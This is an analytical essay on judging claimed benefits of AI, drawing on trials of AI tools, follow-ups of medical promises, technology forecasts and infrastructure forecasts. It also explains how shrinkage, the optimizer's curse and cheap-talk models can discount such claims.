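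Several other factors could explain the result. A city that buys facial recognition may also hire detectives, install more cameras or start other anti-violence programmes at about the same time. Crime fell across much of the United States during this period, and it may have fallen faster in the kinds of cities that adopted the software.

The timing of the effect is also puzzling. The reductions were greater in cities that adopted the software earlier, which could mean that police need years to learn to use it well. But those cities began with the least accurate software, so late adopters should have had an advantage. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also explain that the standard regression for staggered adoption can be biased when the effect varies with the date of adoption.

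The evidence from Chicago is less encouraging. In a thesis on crime in the city after police acquired facial recognition in 2013, Gao found that its use was associated with less vehicle theft, but not with any change in homicide, assault, robbery or four other types of crime. The association with vehicle theft could be due to chance. Even if the software had no effect, Gao's eight tests, if independent, would have about a one in three chance of producing at least one significant result at the 5% level. Ordinary cameras could also explain it, since Slobogin and Brayne cite a study in which video surveillance without facial recognition reduced vehicle crime but not violent crime.

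London's Metropolitan Police has also claimed that facial recognition helped reduce murders. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that the city had 97 murders in 2025, its lowest rate per person on record. The force's commissioner credited a combination of detective work, action against organised crime and new technology such as facial recognition. Some of the people the cameras helped catch may well have been dangerous, but a single year's total for one city offers no comparison, and the commissioner also credited two other causes.

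### A trial of a feared harm

Researchers have tested at least one feared misuse of language models in the same way. Models score well on written biology tests, which raised concern that they could help beginners do dangerous laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

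The trial randomly assigned 76 participants to a group that could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. Four of the 77 participants with the models (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

So few people succeeded that the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The result is compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. There were some signs that the models helped. People with the models succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% versus 55.3%) and got further through 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the uncertainty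 range included no effect.

The finding of "no significant difference" therefore means that a very large effect is unlikely, but it does not show that the models were harmless. The models often produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because a video can show a beginner how to hold a pipette.

The trial is equally strong evidence against a benefit claim. If models could not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, they could not yet replace an experienced teacher in a university or small hospital laboratory.

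### How quickly the results age

By the end of 2026, companies had replaced every model in these trials, in most cases several times. Slow academic publishing makes the results more dated. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied an assistant from 2020, circulated a first draft in 2023, and published in a leading economics journal in 2025. METR published its first trial within weeks, but its follow-up suggests that even this result was out of date within a year.

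Some findings depend on what the model could do, and others on how people behave. The findings about behavior should hold for longer, though better software may eventually change those too.

| Study | Models | More likely to change | More likely to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | GPT-3 | The size of the gain | Beginners gain more than experts from suggested replies |
| Becker and colleagues | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | The slowdown | People misjudge how much time AI saves them |
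| Bastani and colleagues | GPT-4 | Mistakes in the chatbot's answers | Pupils who copy answers learn less |
| Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | How well a model asks about missing symptoms | People leave out symptoms they do not know are important |
| Hong and colleagues | Leading models of mid-2025 | Wrong sequences and materials | Beginners need practice with their hands |

Old trials, whether their results were good or bad, are therefore weak evidence about whether a current tool works. Support agents might gain far more than 15% from a newer model, or its maker might run it without any agents, in which case the figure would no longer apply.

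New trials are also becoming harder to run, because people who depend on a tool will not agree to go without it. Their refusal is some evidence that they find it valuable, but the programmers in METR's first trial also thought they were benefiting. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and trials in which each programmer either always uses AI or never does. It could also set everyone the same fixed task, which would make it easier to find participants. But earlier trials of that kind found gains of 21% and 56%, and METR designed its first trial around real work because it doubted that such results applied outside the laboratory.

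## Follow-up studies of promises in other fields

The trials of support assistants, tutors and health chatbots tested existing tools, so they cannot show how many promised tools were never built. Nobody appears to have followed up a full set of past AI benefit claims, including the forgotten ones. Kalluri and colleagues traced computer vision papers to patents, but they did not start from the benefits claimed in the papers.

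Medical researchers have followed a set of claims about treatments to see whether they came true. Others have scored old technology forecasts, or compared the expected benefits of railways and dams with the actual ones. These studies provide base rates, meaning the share of similar past claims that came true. Anyone who applies a base rate to AI has to judge how similar the past cases are.

### What became of 101 medical promises

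Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003), in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, followed 101 promises for about two decades. They searched the 1979 to 1983 issues of six leading journals, including Science, Nature and Cell, for articles that clearly promised a new treatment or way to prevent disease. Greek and Greek (2010), in *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?*, put the number of articles searched at around 25,000 and quote an estimate that about 500 of these made some claim about future use in people.

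| Stage reached by October 2002 | Number of the 101 promises |
|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 |
| At least one randomised trial with a favourable result | 19 |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 |
| Widely used for the licensed purpose | 1 |

The one big success was the ACE inhibitors, a class of drugs for high blood pressure.

The researchers chose the articles for their promises, regardless of their results, so the count includes the 96 that had led to no licensed treatment. Because the numbers are small, a true licensing rate anywhere from about 2% to 11% would fit the result if the 101 articles were a random sample of such promises.

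Most of the promises, 74 of them, never reached a published randomised trial. Of the 19 with a favourable trial, at least 14 had not become licensed treatments. A favourable trial can be small or misleading, and a drug that works may be no better than the one doctors already use.

The strongest predictor of testing in people was company involvement in the original research. When at least one author worked in industry, clinical testing came about eight times as fast (confidence interval 3 to 19). Ioannidis's *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (2006) gives slightly different figures, a tenfold increase for industry authors and a threefold increase for industry support. Companies probably join projects that already look likely to work, so their involvement may be partly a sign of a project's promise and not a cause of its success. Their involvement also predicted only that a trial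 would take place, and a trial may not lead to a treatment that helps patients.

Many people blame the low success rate on the handover from laboratory to clinic, in which case more money for development would fulfil more of the promises. In *Materializing research promises* (2004), Ioannidis offered another explanation, that basic scientists had often made their claims too early, when they understood only one or two of the many processes behind a disease. If he is right, readers should have been more sceptical of the promises. The counts fit both explanations, and both may be partly true.

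A second team, Hackam and Redelmeier, got a similar result. *Identifying and understanding factors that affect the translation of therapies* (Lalu, Montroy and colleagues, 2020) reports that they followed 76 promising treatments from leading journals between 1980 and 2000. Clinical trials tested 42 of the treatments, and regulators approved eight, or about 10% of the 76. Hackam and Redelmeier included only studies with more than 500 citations, which probably raised the approval rate, because people keep citing a study whose treatment succeeds.

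### How long a promise takes

In 2008 Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ioannidis and two colleagues studied 32 treatments that became prominent. Each had at least one study that reported a benefit and had been cited 1,000 or more times. Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research* reports that the median time from a treatment's first description or patent to the first such study was 24 years, and that half of the treatments took between 14 and 44 years.

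Treatments whose benefits later research confirmed, or at least did not challenge, had taken a median of 17 years, compared with 44 years for those that later research wholly or partly refuted. Vitamin E, for instance, had been on sale for decades before researchers claimed that it greatly improved survival. The team concluded that people should be especially careful with claims of large benefits from old treatments.

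The 24-year figure should not be combined with the results of the 101-promise study, because its count starts when someone first described or patented the substance, which may be long before anyone promised a treatment. It also leaves out every treatment that never became famous. Other estimates have similar problems. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The Answer Is 17 Years, What Is the Question*, reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found few that they could compare, because the researchers had measured different things from different starting points.

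Even so, with a delay this long, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues may have stopped counting too soon, and some of the 101 promises may have been fulfilled after 2002. But they also found that a promise with no published human study after 10 to 12 years was unlikely to get one later, so the outcomes of most of the promises probably didn't change after 2002.

A cut-off like this would be very useful for AI, where most benefit claims have no deadline. Ten years ago, Face2Face promised video calls that match a speaker's face to a translator, and these have still only reached the demonstration stage. That promise is now close to the medical cut-off, and the cut-off for software should probably come sooner because software usually takes less time to develop than a drug.

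### Forecasts of technology

Researchers who score old forecasts get very different hit rates, mostly because they count different things as hits. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts from five sources, one of them a novel. The forecasts were made in the 1990s or around 2000, and nearly all were about the year 2020. Ten senior US Army scientists scored them from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"), with four to ten of them judging each forecast.

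The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about information, such as sensors, electronic warfare and command systems, averaged 0.87, while forecasts about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti cite an earlier study by Albright that found the same pattern. Forecasts made in 1967 for 2000 were about 80% correct for computers and communications, but less than 50% correct for other fields. Albright suggested that computing had been easier to predict because its costs were already falling steadily in 1967.

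A technology earned full marks if a working system had passed its tests, if someone was selling it, or if anyone was using it even experimentally. These are the two lowest rungs of the outcome ladder. Kott and Perconti had a good reason for this rule, since armies often don't buy a weapon until they need it. But it means that the 0.76 score measures how well forecasts predicted what engineers can build. They also give a figure of 89%, which counts a forecast as correct if people are still making progress in the area and investing in it, so a promise could count as correct for decades without helping anybody.

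Other choices made the forecasts look better or worse. Kott and Perconti left out statements that were too vague to judge, a group that would include many AI benefit claims. But they also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "X may be possible if research goes well" became "X will be available". They scored the forecasts about two years before 2020 and did not count the new technologies that no one had forecast.

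*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a different rule about timing from Kott and Perconti's. According to Kott and Perconti, it counted a forecast as a success only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year. For example, if someone predicted in 2000 that a device would exist by 2010, the forecast period was ten years, so the device had to appear between 2007 and 2013. A device that appeared in 2005 would be a miss under this rule but a hit under Kott and Perconti's, and the reverse would be true if it appeared in 2012.

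By this rule, 38% to 39% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer-range ones did. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. The forecast dates were as likely to be too late as too early. As in the other studies, forecasts about computers did better than most, though Fye and colleagues could not explain why.

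Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* warns that these studies all share many weaknesses. Still, three teams using different rules found that computing was easier to predict. That is some reason to take technical promises about AI seriously, but no reason to believe promises about how it will benefit people, because none of the forecasts counted as correct required anyone to be better off.

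### Expected benefits of railways, roads and dams

Before a government builds something large, planners usually estimate how many people will use it. In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) compared such estimates with the results. They collected 2,062 projects from 104 countries and had figures on benefits for 786 of them. In the table, a ratio of 1 means the project delivered exactly the benefit its planners expected, and 0.66 means it delivered about a third less.

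| Type of project | Projects with benefit figures | Average actual benefit divided by forecast benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Bus rapid transit | 4 | 0.42 |
| Rail | 74 | 0.66 |
| Tunnels | 23 | 0.81 |
| Dams | 84 | 0.89 |
| Power plants | 23 | 0.94 |
| Roads | 532 | 0.96 |
| Bridges | 26 | 0.96 |
| Buildings | 20 | 0.99 |

On average, planners did not underestimate the benefits of any of the eight types of project. Flyvbjerg and Bester conclude that cost-benefit analyses are so misleading as to be "worse than worthless", which is too strong for the benefit forecasts alone. The benefits of roads, bridges, buildings and power plants came within 6% of their forecasts on average, and the main problem with these projects was that they cost more than planned. The large shortfall for rail is based on a fair number of projects, but the figure for bus rapid transit comes from only four. Flyvbjerg and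 Bester give 0.94 as the overall average weighted by number of projects, though the figures in their table give about 0.92.

Individual projects also varied widely around these averages. Denmark's Great Belt bridge delivered 90% more benefit than its planners expected. More than five years after it opened, the Channel Tunnel had only 45% of the train passengers forecast for its first year, and passenger numbers never reached the forecast.

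The difference between roads and rail may be relevant to AI. Planners of a new road can count the cars on the old one, whereas a new railway depends on people changing how they travel. The uses of language models that caught on fastest, such as editing text and answering questions, also met needs people already had. Lip-matched video calls and avatars in headsets require more change from their users. This is only an analogy, but it suggests that claimed benefits deserve more scepticism when they depend on new habits.

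Flyvbjerg and Bester mostly had figures for the first year only, and they measured benefits in the planners' own units, such as passengers. Their ratios are therefore closer to a measure of use than of whether people's lives improved. The ratios also leave out projects that were never built, such as cancelled railways, whereas the 101-promise study counts an abandoned drug as a failure. An AI benefit claim can be wrong about whether the benefit arrives at all, which the medical figures measure, or about how large it is when it does, which the construction figures measure.

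Flyvbjerg and Bester attribute the bias to optimism or deliberate misrepresentation, but point out that it could arise even if every forecaster were honest. If officials approve the projects with the best forecasts, they will tend to pick ones whose benefits forecasters happened to overestimate. The same would happen to a funder who chose among AI proposals by promised benefit.

### Whether these rates apply to AI

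The medical base rate is probably too low for many AI products. A drug company needs years of trials and a licence before it can sell a drug, while a software company can usually release a product as soon as it works. Few of the 101 promised medical advances could have spread as fast as ChatGPT did, even if they had worked perfectly. AI researchers also often work for the companies that would sell the product, and in medicine that kind of tie was the best predictor that a promise would advance.

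The results in AI are mixed. Six of the eight uses that OpenAI and Meta named for GPT-2, GPT-3 and Galactica are now widespread, but none of the seven main uses promised for face synthesis is. Pooling them would give a success rate of 40%, but that figure would be nearly meaningless because these fields and papers are not a random sample. Adding one more field could easily halve it.

There are also reasons to expect a lower rate. The medical articles had to promise a treatment or a preventive, so readers at least knew what kind of product to look for. Birhane and colleagues found that machine learning papers often claim a social benefit without explaining how the work would produce it. A promised benefit seems less likely to occur when the researchers have not worked out who would use their method, or how.

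The lack of trials matters even more. A licensed drug has usually passed a test of whether it helps patients, so good evidence in medicine tends to come before wide use, while in AI it comes afterwards, if at all. For example, chatbots were already a common source of health advice when Bean and colleagues tested whether they helped. Wide use of an AI tool is therefore weaker evidence of benefit than wide use of a drug.

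AI benefit claims probably lead to marketed products much more often than 5% of the time, and to wide use much more often than 1% of the time. Nobody has shown that they lead to measured benefits any more often than medical promises do. The rates also depend on the type of claim. A new drug designed with AI, for example, still has to go through trials and licensing, so the medical rate is a much better guide to its prospects than the rate for chatbots.

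### Benefits that nobody promised

The classic attempt to measure the unexpected benefits of research is a 1976 study by Julius Comroe, a physiologist, and Robert Dripps, an anaesthetist. They worked backwards from major advances in the treatment of heart and lung disease to the articles that had made them possible. Greek and Greek report that 41% of the articles Comroe and Dripps judged essential had no clinical aim when the research was done, and that 62% of the key articles described basic research. Supporters of basic research have cited the study ever since.

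Comroe and Dripps's method was poor. They asked scientists which advances and articles mattered, but did not make clear whom they asked or how they defined a key article. Richard Smith, later editor of the British Medical Journal, objected in 1987 that they had left out the discovery that smoking harms the heart and lungs, which had done more for patients than most treatments. Jonathan Grant and colleagues tried to repeat the work with a revised method and found that only 2% to 21% of the research behind clinical advances was basic. They called the original "not repeatable, reliable, or valid". Greek and Greek, who relay these criticisms, oppose the use of animals in basic research and so have a reason to stress them, but leaving out the smoking discovery is hard to defend.

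Even a perfect version of the study could not show how much basic research led to no success, because it starts from successes and traces them back to the research behind them. It can show that some basic research led to successes, but that alone is not a reason to do such research.

Hutchins, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting translational progress in biomedical research*, avoided this problem by starting from all papers, whether or not they promised anything, and checking which ones a clinical trial or treatment guideline later cited. About a quarter of the papers published in 1995 were cited this way within 20 years. Papers on human subjects were cited more often than papers on animals, cells or molecules alone (30% compared with 14%). Hutchins and colleagues also found that clinical researchers had cited the original papers for every discovery that won the Nobel Prize in medicine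 from 1995 to 2018, except the work on the body's daily rhythms.

Hutchins and colleagues acknowledge that a citation does not mean a patient was cured. But their figures support a modest version of what Comroe and Dripps believed, since about one in seven of the papers with no human focus ended up informing clinical work.

Unforeseen benefits are a good argument for funding research in general but a weaker one for funding a risky project, because safe research produces surprises too. Someone who defends a risky project this way would have to explain why it should produce more unforeseen benefits than safer work with the same funding, and why unforeseen harms should not count as well.

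### A follow-up study for AI

The missing study is feasible. Researchers could draw a random sample of papers from the main conferences on machine learning, vision and language between 2014 and 2016, and keep every paper that names a benefit to people. About a third of the famous papers that Birhane and colleagues read did so. At that rate, a team would need to read around 940 papers to collect 300 claims. If 5% of the 300 had reached wide use, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points. Famous papers alone would be easier to trace, but would probably repeat Hackam and Redelmeier's problem.

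The impact statements that NeurIPS required in 2020 would make a good second sample. Researchers wrote them all in the same year under the same instructions, and a ten-year follow-up will be possible in 2030.

Two people should read each paper independently and record the promised use, who would benefit and any date given. Claims too vague to check should have their own category, because counting them as failures would be unfair and dropping them would make the field look more reliable than it is. Lalu and colleagues planned this kind of double reading for their new medical study, with a third person to settle disagreements. A language model could do the first sorting if people checked a sample of its labels.

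Hindsight is a harder problem. A reader in 2026 knows that chatbots succeeded, and may find a vague 2015 remark about "dialogue systems" more specific than it was. The training data of today's language models also includes that outcome. Having one team record the claims and another look for the outcomes would help.

The second team could record which rung of the outcome ladder each use had reached after five and ten years. Ten years is a sensible limit given the medical cut-off of 10 to 12 years, although it would miss a few slow successes. For each use that came about, the team should record separately whether the paper contributed to it. Galactica, for example, probably did little to bring about the uses that Meta promised for it. Evidence could come from product documentation, shared code, patents and interviews with engineers, though companies will keep some of it secret.

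The team should trace harms on the same ladder, including harms the papers did not mention. To find unexpected benefits, it could also trace a random list of successful AI products back to the research behind them, as Comroe and Dripps did for medicine, but with the list and definitions fixed in advance.

Lalu and colleagues also planned to compare the treatments that succeeded with similar ones that failed, to see how the original studies differed. Such a comparison would be especially useful to funders. An AI team could test in the same way whether promises come true more often when researchers explain them properly, name the people who would benefit, or work with an organisation that would use the result. Reviewers who ask for better-argued benefit claims assume that such claims are more likely to come true, but nobody has tested this assumption.

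## How much to discount a stated benefit

Funders and regulators cannot wait ten years for such a study. They have to decide about risky projects now, usually with only a promised benefit and an estimate of the harm. Comparing the two directly would favour the project, because many promises fail. They should first apply a discount, which is a reduction in the stated benefit to allow for claims that fail or fall short. (Economists also use the word for giving less weight to future years, which is a separate matter.)

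### A first calculation

Suppose a company wants to release software that can animate anyone's photograph. The company promises benefits worth $100 million a year, mostly from cheaper dubbing and training videos. Regulators have studied the likely fraud and abuse and expect $10 million of harm a year. The stated benefit is ten times the expected harm.

The regulators can discount the promise by multiplying it by three fractions:

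expected benefit = stated benefit × chance of wide use × fraction of the stated size achieved × counterfactual share

They think the software has a 30% chance of wide use. If people use it widely, they expect it to deliver half the promised benefit, and they think 40% of that would not have come from rivals or a safer product. The expected benefit is then $100 million × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = $6 million a year, which is less than the expected harm. Together, these three moderate discounts reduce the promised benefit by 94%.

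Suppose the safer product is a service that animates only a fixed set of paid actors, and the regulators learn that few customers would accept it. If they raise the counterfactual share to 0.8, the expected benefit doubles to $12 million and the release looks worthwhile. News about a rival would be harder to include, because it would change the estimates of both harm and benefit.

The regulators can also work backwards from the point where the release breaks even, which is an expected benefit of $10 million, or a 90% discount. The table shows how high each fraction would have to be to reach that point if the other two stayed at their original values.

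| Fraction | Original estimate | Needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of wide use | 30% | 50% |
| Fraction of the stated size achieved | 50% | 83% |
| Counterfactual share | 40% | 67% |

People who disagree about the chance of wide use may still agree that it is below 50%, in which case they do not need to settle the exact figure.

Each fraction must be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The 40%, for example, is the counterfactual share if the software is popular. Software that meets an obvious need has a good chance of being widely used, but rivals are probably building it too, so someone who estimates the two fractions separately may overestimate both.

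### Shrinkage

Multiplying by fractions has a serious weakness, because the company could get approval just by writing a bigger number. If it had promised $1 billion, the same fractions would give $60 million and the release would easily be approved.

Shrinkage solves this by moving an uncertain estimate toward the average of similar cases, and moving it further when the estimate is noisier. The usual formula is:

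estimate = m + w(x − m)

w = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

Here x is the claimed benefit and m is the average benefit of similar past projects, including those that came to nothing. The prior variance measures how much the true benefits of those projects differed, and the error variance measures how far claims like this one tend to be from the true benefit. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.) The weight, w, is the fraction of the gap between m and x by which the decision-maker should move the estimate from m toward x.

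Suppose past projects brought an average of $10 million a year, with a standard deviation of $10 million, and the error in the company's claim has a standard deviation of $30 million. Then w is 100 / (100 + 900) = 0.1, and the estimate is 10 + 0.1 × 90 = $19 million. The table shows how the estimate changes with these assumptions, with all amounts in millions of dollars.

| Case | Claim | Error in the claim | Spread of past projects | Weight | Estimate |
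|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's claim | 100 | 30 | 10 | 0.1 | 19 |
| The same claim with better evidence | 100 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 55 |
| A smaller claim with very good evidence | 60 | 5 | 10 | 0.8 | 50 |
| A claim ten times as large and as uncertain | 1,000 | 300 | 10 | 0.001 | 11 |
| The company's claim, if past projects varied enormously | 100 | 30 | 100 | 0.92 | 93 |

A well-supported promise of $60 million is therefore worth more than a shaky promise of $100 million. The billion-dollar promise is worth even less, because its extra uncertainty outweighs its extra size.

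The $19 million already allows for failure and exaggeration, since the average includes failed projects. Multiplying it by the chance of wide use would discount for failure twice. If the average covers all the good that past projects did, the regulators still have to multiply it by the counterfactual share. A share of 0.4 gives $7.6 million, which is too little to justify the release, while a share of 0.8 gives $15.2 million, which is enough.

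### The optimizer's curse

Honest estimates also need to be discounted, because whoever picks the highest of several forecasts will tend to pick one that is too high. Flyvbjerg and Bester made this point about construction projects, and Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, worked out how far the result can fall short of the chosen forecast.

They illustrated this with three options that are all worth zero. If the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three estimates will average 0.85. With 30 options, the highest estimate will exceed the true value by about two standard deviations on average, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. If a funder compared 30 proposals, each truly worth $10 million, using estimates whose errors had a standard deviation of $30 million, the funder would expect about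 $70 million from the best-looking one.

The curse weakens when one option really is better than the others, but more slowly than the original paper stated. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in one of the paper's simulations. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 they first reported.

One remedy for overstated benefits is to shrink every estimate before ranking the options. If all the estimates are equally uncertain and come from the same kind of project, this leaves the ranking unchanged, so a funder with a fixed budget and only safe projects could almost ignore the adjustment. It matters much more for risky projects, because the funder has to know whether the top-ranked project's benefit exceeds its harm.

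Shrinkage may also change which projects people propose. Kessler (2026), in *Rewarding Noise*, studied this at Amazon, where product teams test new features on randomly chosen customers and receive credit for the measured gains. If Amazon takes those gains at face value, a team can do well by running many small, noisy tests, since a few will look excellent by luck. In 2024 one part of Amazon's service began to judge tests by shrunken scores, using the formula above. (Amazon already offered shrunken scores, but it had assumed such a large spread in the features' true effects that they barely differed from the raw ones, as in the last row of the table.)

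Kessler compared five months before the change with the same five months a year later. Teams ran about 15% fewer tests, and the typical error fell by over 30%. They launched less than half as many features, but Kessler estimates that testing became about 60% more valuable. The managers had changed their launch rules at the same time, so shrinkage may not explain all of these differences, though Kessler found no similar differences in another part of Amazon that kept the raw scores.

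Amazon had measurements from thousands of customers that it could discount, while an AI researcher who promises better medicine often has none. But the incentive is similar, because a funder who takes promises at face value rewards researchers for making many bold, vague ones.

### Karnofsky's argument and heavy tails

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for shrinkage in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He was criticising donors who chose charities by multiplying rough guesses together. Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics for him.

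In Karnofsky's example, a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars is a better bet than one with three reviews averaging five. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, adjusted for small numbers of reviews by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score. A beer with one perfect review then stays near the average, while one with hundreds of perfect reviews scores close to the maximum.

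He also objects to multiplying estimates that look too optimistic by an arbitrary figure, such as 10%. His extreme example is a stranger who threatens to harm a vast number of people unless you hand over a few dollars. Even if you are 99.99% sure the threat is empty, the stranger can always name a number large enough to outweigh your doubt. Shrinkage prevents this. If the average is 0, the spread is 1, and the error in a claim of size X is as large as X, the estimate is X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 then gives an estimate of about 0.1, and a claim of 100 gives about 0.01.

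This result depends heavily on the shape of the prior, the distribution of true values that the decision-maker assumes before hearing the claim. The formula above assumes a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which extreme values are almost impossible. In the photograph example, a project truly worth $100 million would be nine standard deviations above the average. The chance of a value that high under a bell curve is less than one in a billion billion, so the regulators would have practically ruled out the company's claim before hearing it.

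*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply to Karnofsky, makes this objection to his examples. It also warns that someone claiming a benefit may already have lowered the figure to allow for the usual rate of failure. Lowering it again would then penalize careful researchers, so a decision-maker should ask how they reached it. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that people should adjust rough estimates but argued that the true values often do not follow a bell curve.

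Very large successes do happen. ACE inhibitors were in the same set of medical promises as 96 treatments that were never licensed, and few people in 2019 foresaw how many people would use language models. A heavy-tailed prior allows for such successes by giving huge benefits a small but not negligible probability.

Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019) compared the two kinds of prior in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, using data from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Most changes to Bing had tiny effects, but a few had large ones. Azevedo and colleagues found that a company using a heavy-tailed prior should shrink modest results strongly, because most of them are luck, and shrink the most extreme results very little.

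Suppose 81 of every 82 past projects produced benefits of about $8.9 million each, and the other produced $100 million. The average and standard deviation are both still $10 million. With the same error of $30 million, a claim of $100 million now leads to an estimate of about $59 million, compared with $19 million under the bell curve. A claim of $40 million leads to an estimate of about $9 million, compared with $13 million under the bell curve.

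Heavy tails therefore weaken Karnofsky's argument considerably, but they help the company only if its errors are honest mistakes. If one in 20 ordinary projects makes the kind of claim that a real $100 million project would make, the estimate falls from $59 million to about $25 million, because large successes are so rare that even a few exaggerated claims outnumber them.

A decision-maker can also make the tails too heavy. When GiveWell tried extremely heavy-tailed distributions for *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014), the averages were unrealistically high, and it used medians instead. With heavy enough tails, almost any project looks worthwhile on average because of a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. The regulators should therefore ask how often projects like this one have succeeded on the scale the company promises.

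### Claims by people who want approval

A company gains when its research is approved, so its claim of a benefit is weaker evidence than the same claim from someone with nothing at stake. How much weaker depends on how often people make the same claim about projects that turn out to be unsuccessful.

Suppose 5% of 1,000 projects will succeed, and that a large benefit is promised by 90% of the successful projects (45) and 80% of the unsuccessful ones (760). Of the 805 projects that make the promise, 45 will succeed, or 5.6%. Knowing that a project makes the promise therefore raises its estimated chance of success by only about 0.6 percentage points.

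This calculation holds even if no one is lying. Researchers whose projects will fail may believe in them as sincerely as those whose projects will succeed, so sincerity doesn't help the funder tell the two groups apart.

Economists call a statement cheap talk when nobody can check it and making it doesn't directly affect the speaker's payoff. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that people can still learn something from cheap talk, and that they learn more when the speaker's interests are closer to their own. They won't believe exact figures from a speaker whose interests differ from theirs, but they may believe broad ranges.

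This example applies the equations in *Cheap Talk*, an MIT lecture (Wolitzky, 2024). Suppose a project's true benefit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A researcher knows the figure but wants the funder to act as if it were 10 points higher. If the funder believed exact figures, the researcher would add 10 to each one, and the funder would soon stop believing them. The most the researcher can credibly reveal is whether the benefit is above or below 30.

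The dividing line is 30 because a researcher whose project is worth exactly 30 has no preference between saying "low" and saying "high". The funder takes "low" to mean 15, the average of 0 to 30, and "high" to mean 65, the average of 30 to 100. This researcher would like the funder to believe 40, which is equally far from both. Anyone with a worse project prefers "low" and anyone with a better one prefers "high", so both have a reason to tell the truth. If the researcher wanted the funder to believe a figure 25 or more points too high, no such line would exist and the funder could learn nothing.

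A company that wants approval regardless of the truth is in the worst position to be believed. Wolitzky notes that a listener who must say yes or no learns nothing from cheap talk if the speaker always wants a yes. But even such a speaker can sometimes make an honest comparison. In another of his examples, a seller has two products and the buyer will take at most one. The seller earns the same from either, so it has no reason to lie about which is better, and the buyer can believe what it says. This raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds.

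Regulators could ask a company which of its promised uses is most likely to succeed. The answer would be credible only if the company gained equally from every answer, and it often wouldn't. Companies that sell facial recognition, for example, have a strong reason to mention finding missing children first.

Evidence that others can check is much more useful than a promise. Suppose 60% of projects that will succeed could pass a small independent trial, compared with 4% of those that will fail. In the same group of 1,000 projects, 30 successes and 38 failures would pass. A project that passed would have a 44% chance of success, while one backed only by the promise would have a 5.6% chance.

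If a company can withhold evidence but not falsify it, its silence is also informative. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, described a salesman who knows a product's quality and a buyer who can tell when the salesman is withholding something. The buyer should assume that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the seller of the best product will show all the evidence. The seller of the second-best product then looks worse by staying silent and has to do the same, and so on down to the worst.

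By this reasoning, a company that publishes its user numbers but not its trial results deserves suspicion, provided the decision-maker knows that it has those results. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* explains that the chain of disclosures can break down when the listener isn't sure what the speaker knows. A company that publishes no trial results may have hidden a bad one, or may never have run a trial. A decision-maker can reduce this doubt by asking the company to list its studies. Companies can also have decent reasons for silence, such as protecting patients' privacy.

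Most benefit claims fall somewhere between the salesman's evidence and pure cheap talk. A researcher who makes absurd promises may lose the respect of colleagues, which gives a claim some weight. But as Kou and colleagues found, nobody in machine learning has the job of checking what became of old promises, so this penalty is probably small.

### Choosing the past cases

Both methods need figures from past cases, which can be obtained through reference-class forecasting. Bent Flyvbjerg, one of the researchers behind the figures on railways and dams, developed this procedure from the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on overconfident predictions. The forecaster collects finished projects of the same kind and compares the forecast for each with the result, then assumes that the new project will do about as well against its forecast as the others did, unless there is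 strong evidence that it differs. A railway planner would multiply the expected number of passengers by 0.66, the average ratio of actual to forecast passengers for rail. A more cautious planner might use a lower ratio that most past railways had reached.

This procedure keeps planners from arguing that their own project is special, but they can still argue about which projects are comparable. Karnofsky asks whether someone judging a deworming charity should compare it with other deworming charities, health charities, or all charities. His readers also found it hard to choose. One of them, David Barry, calculated what the average charity would spend per life saved if a charity in the top 5% spent $100. The average would be about $4,500 if charities differ enormously in cost-effectiveness, but only about $260 if they differ much less.

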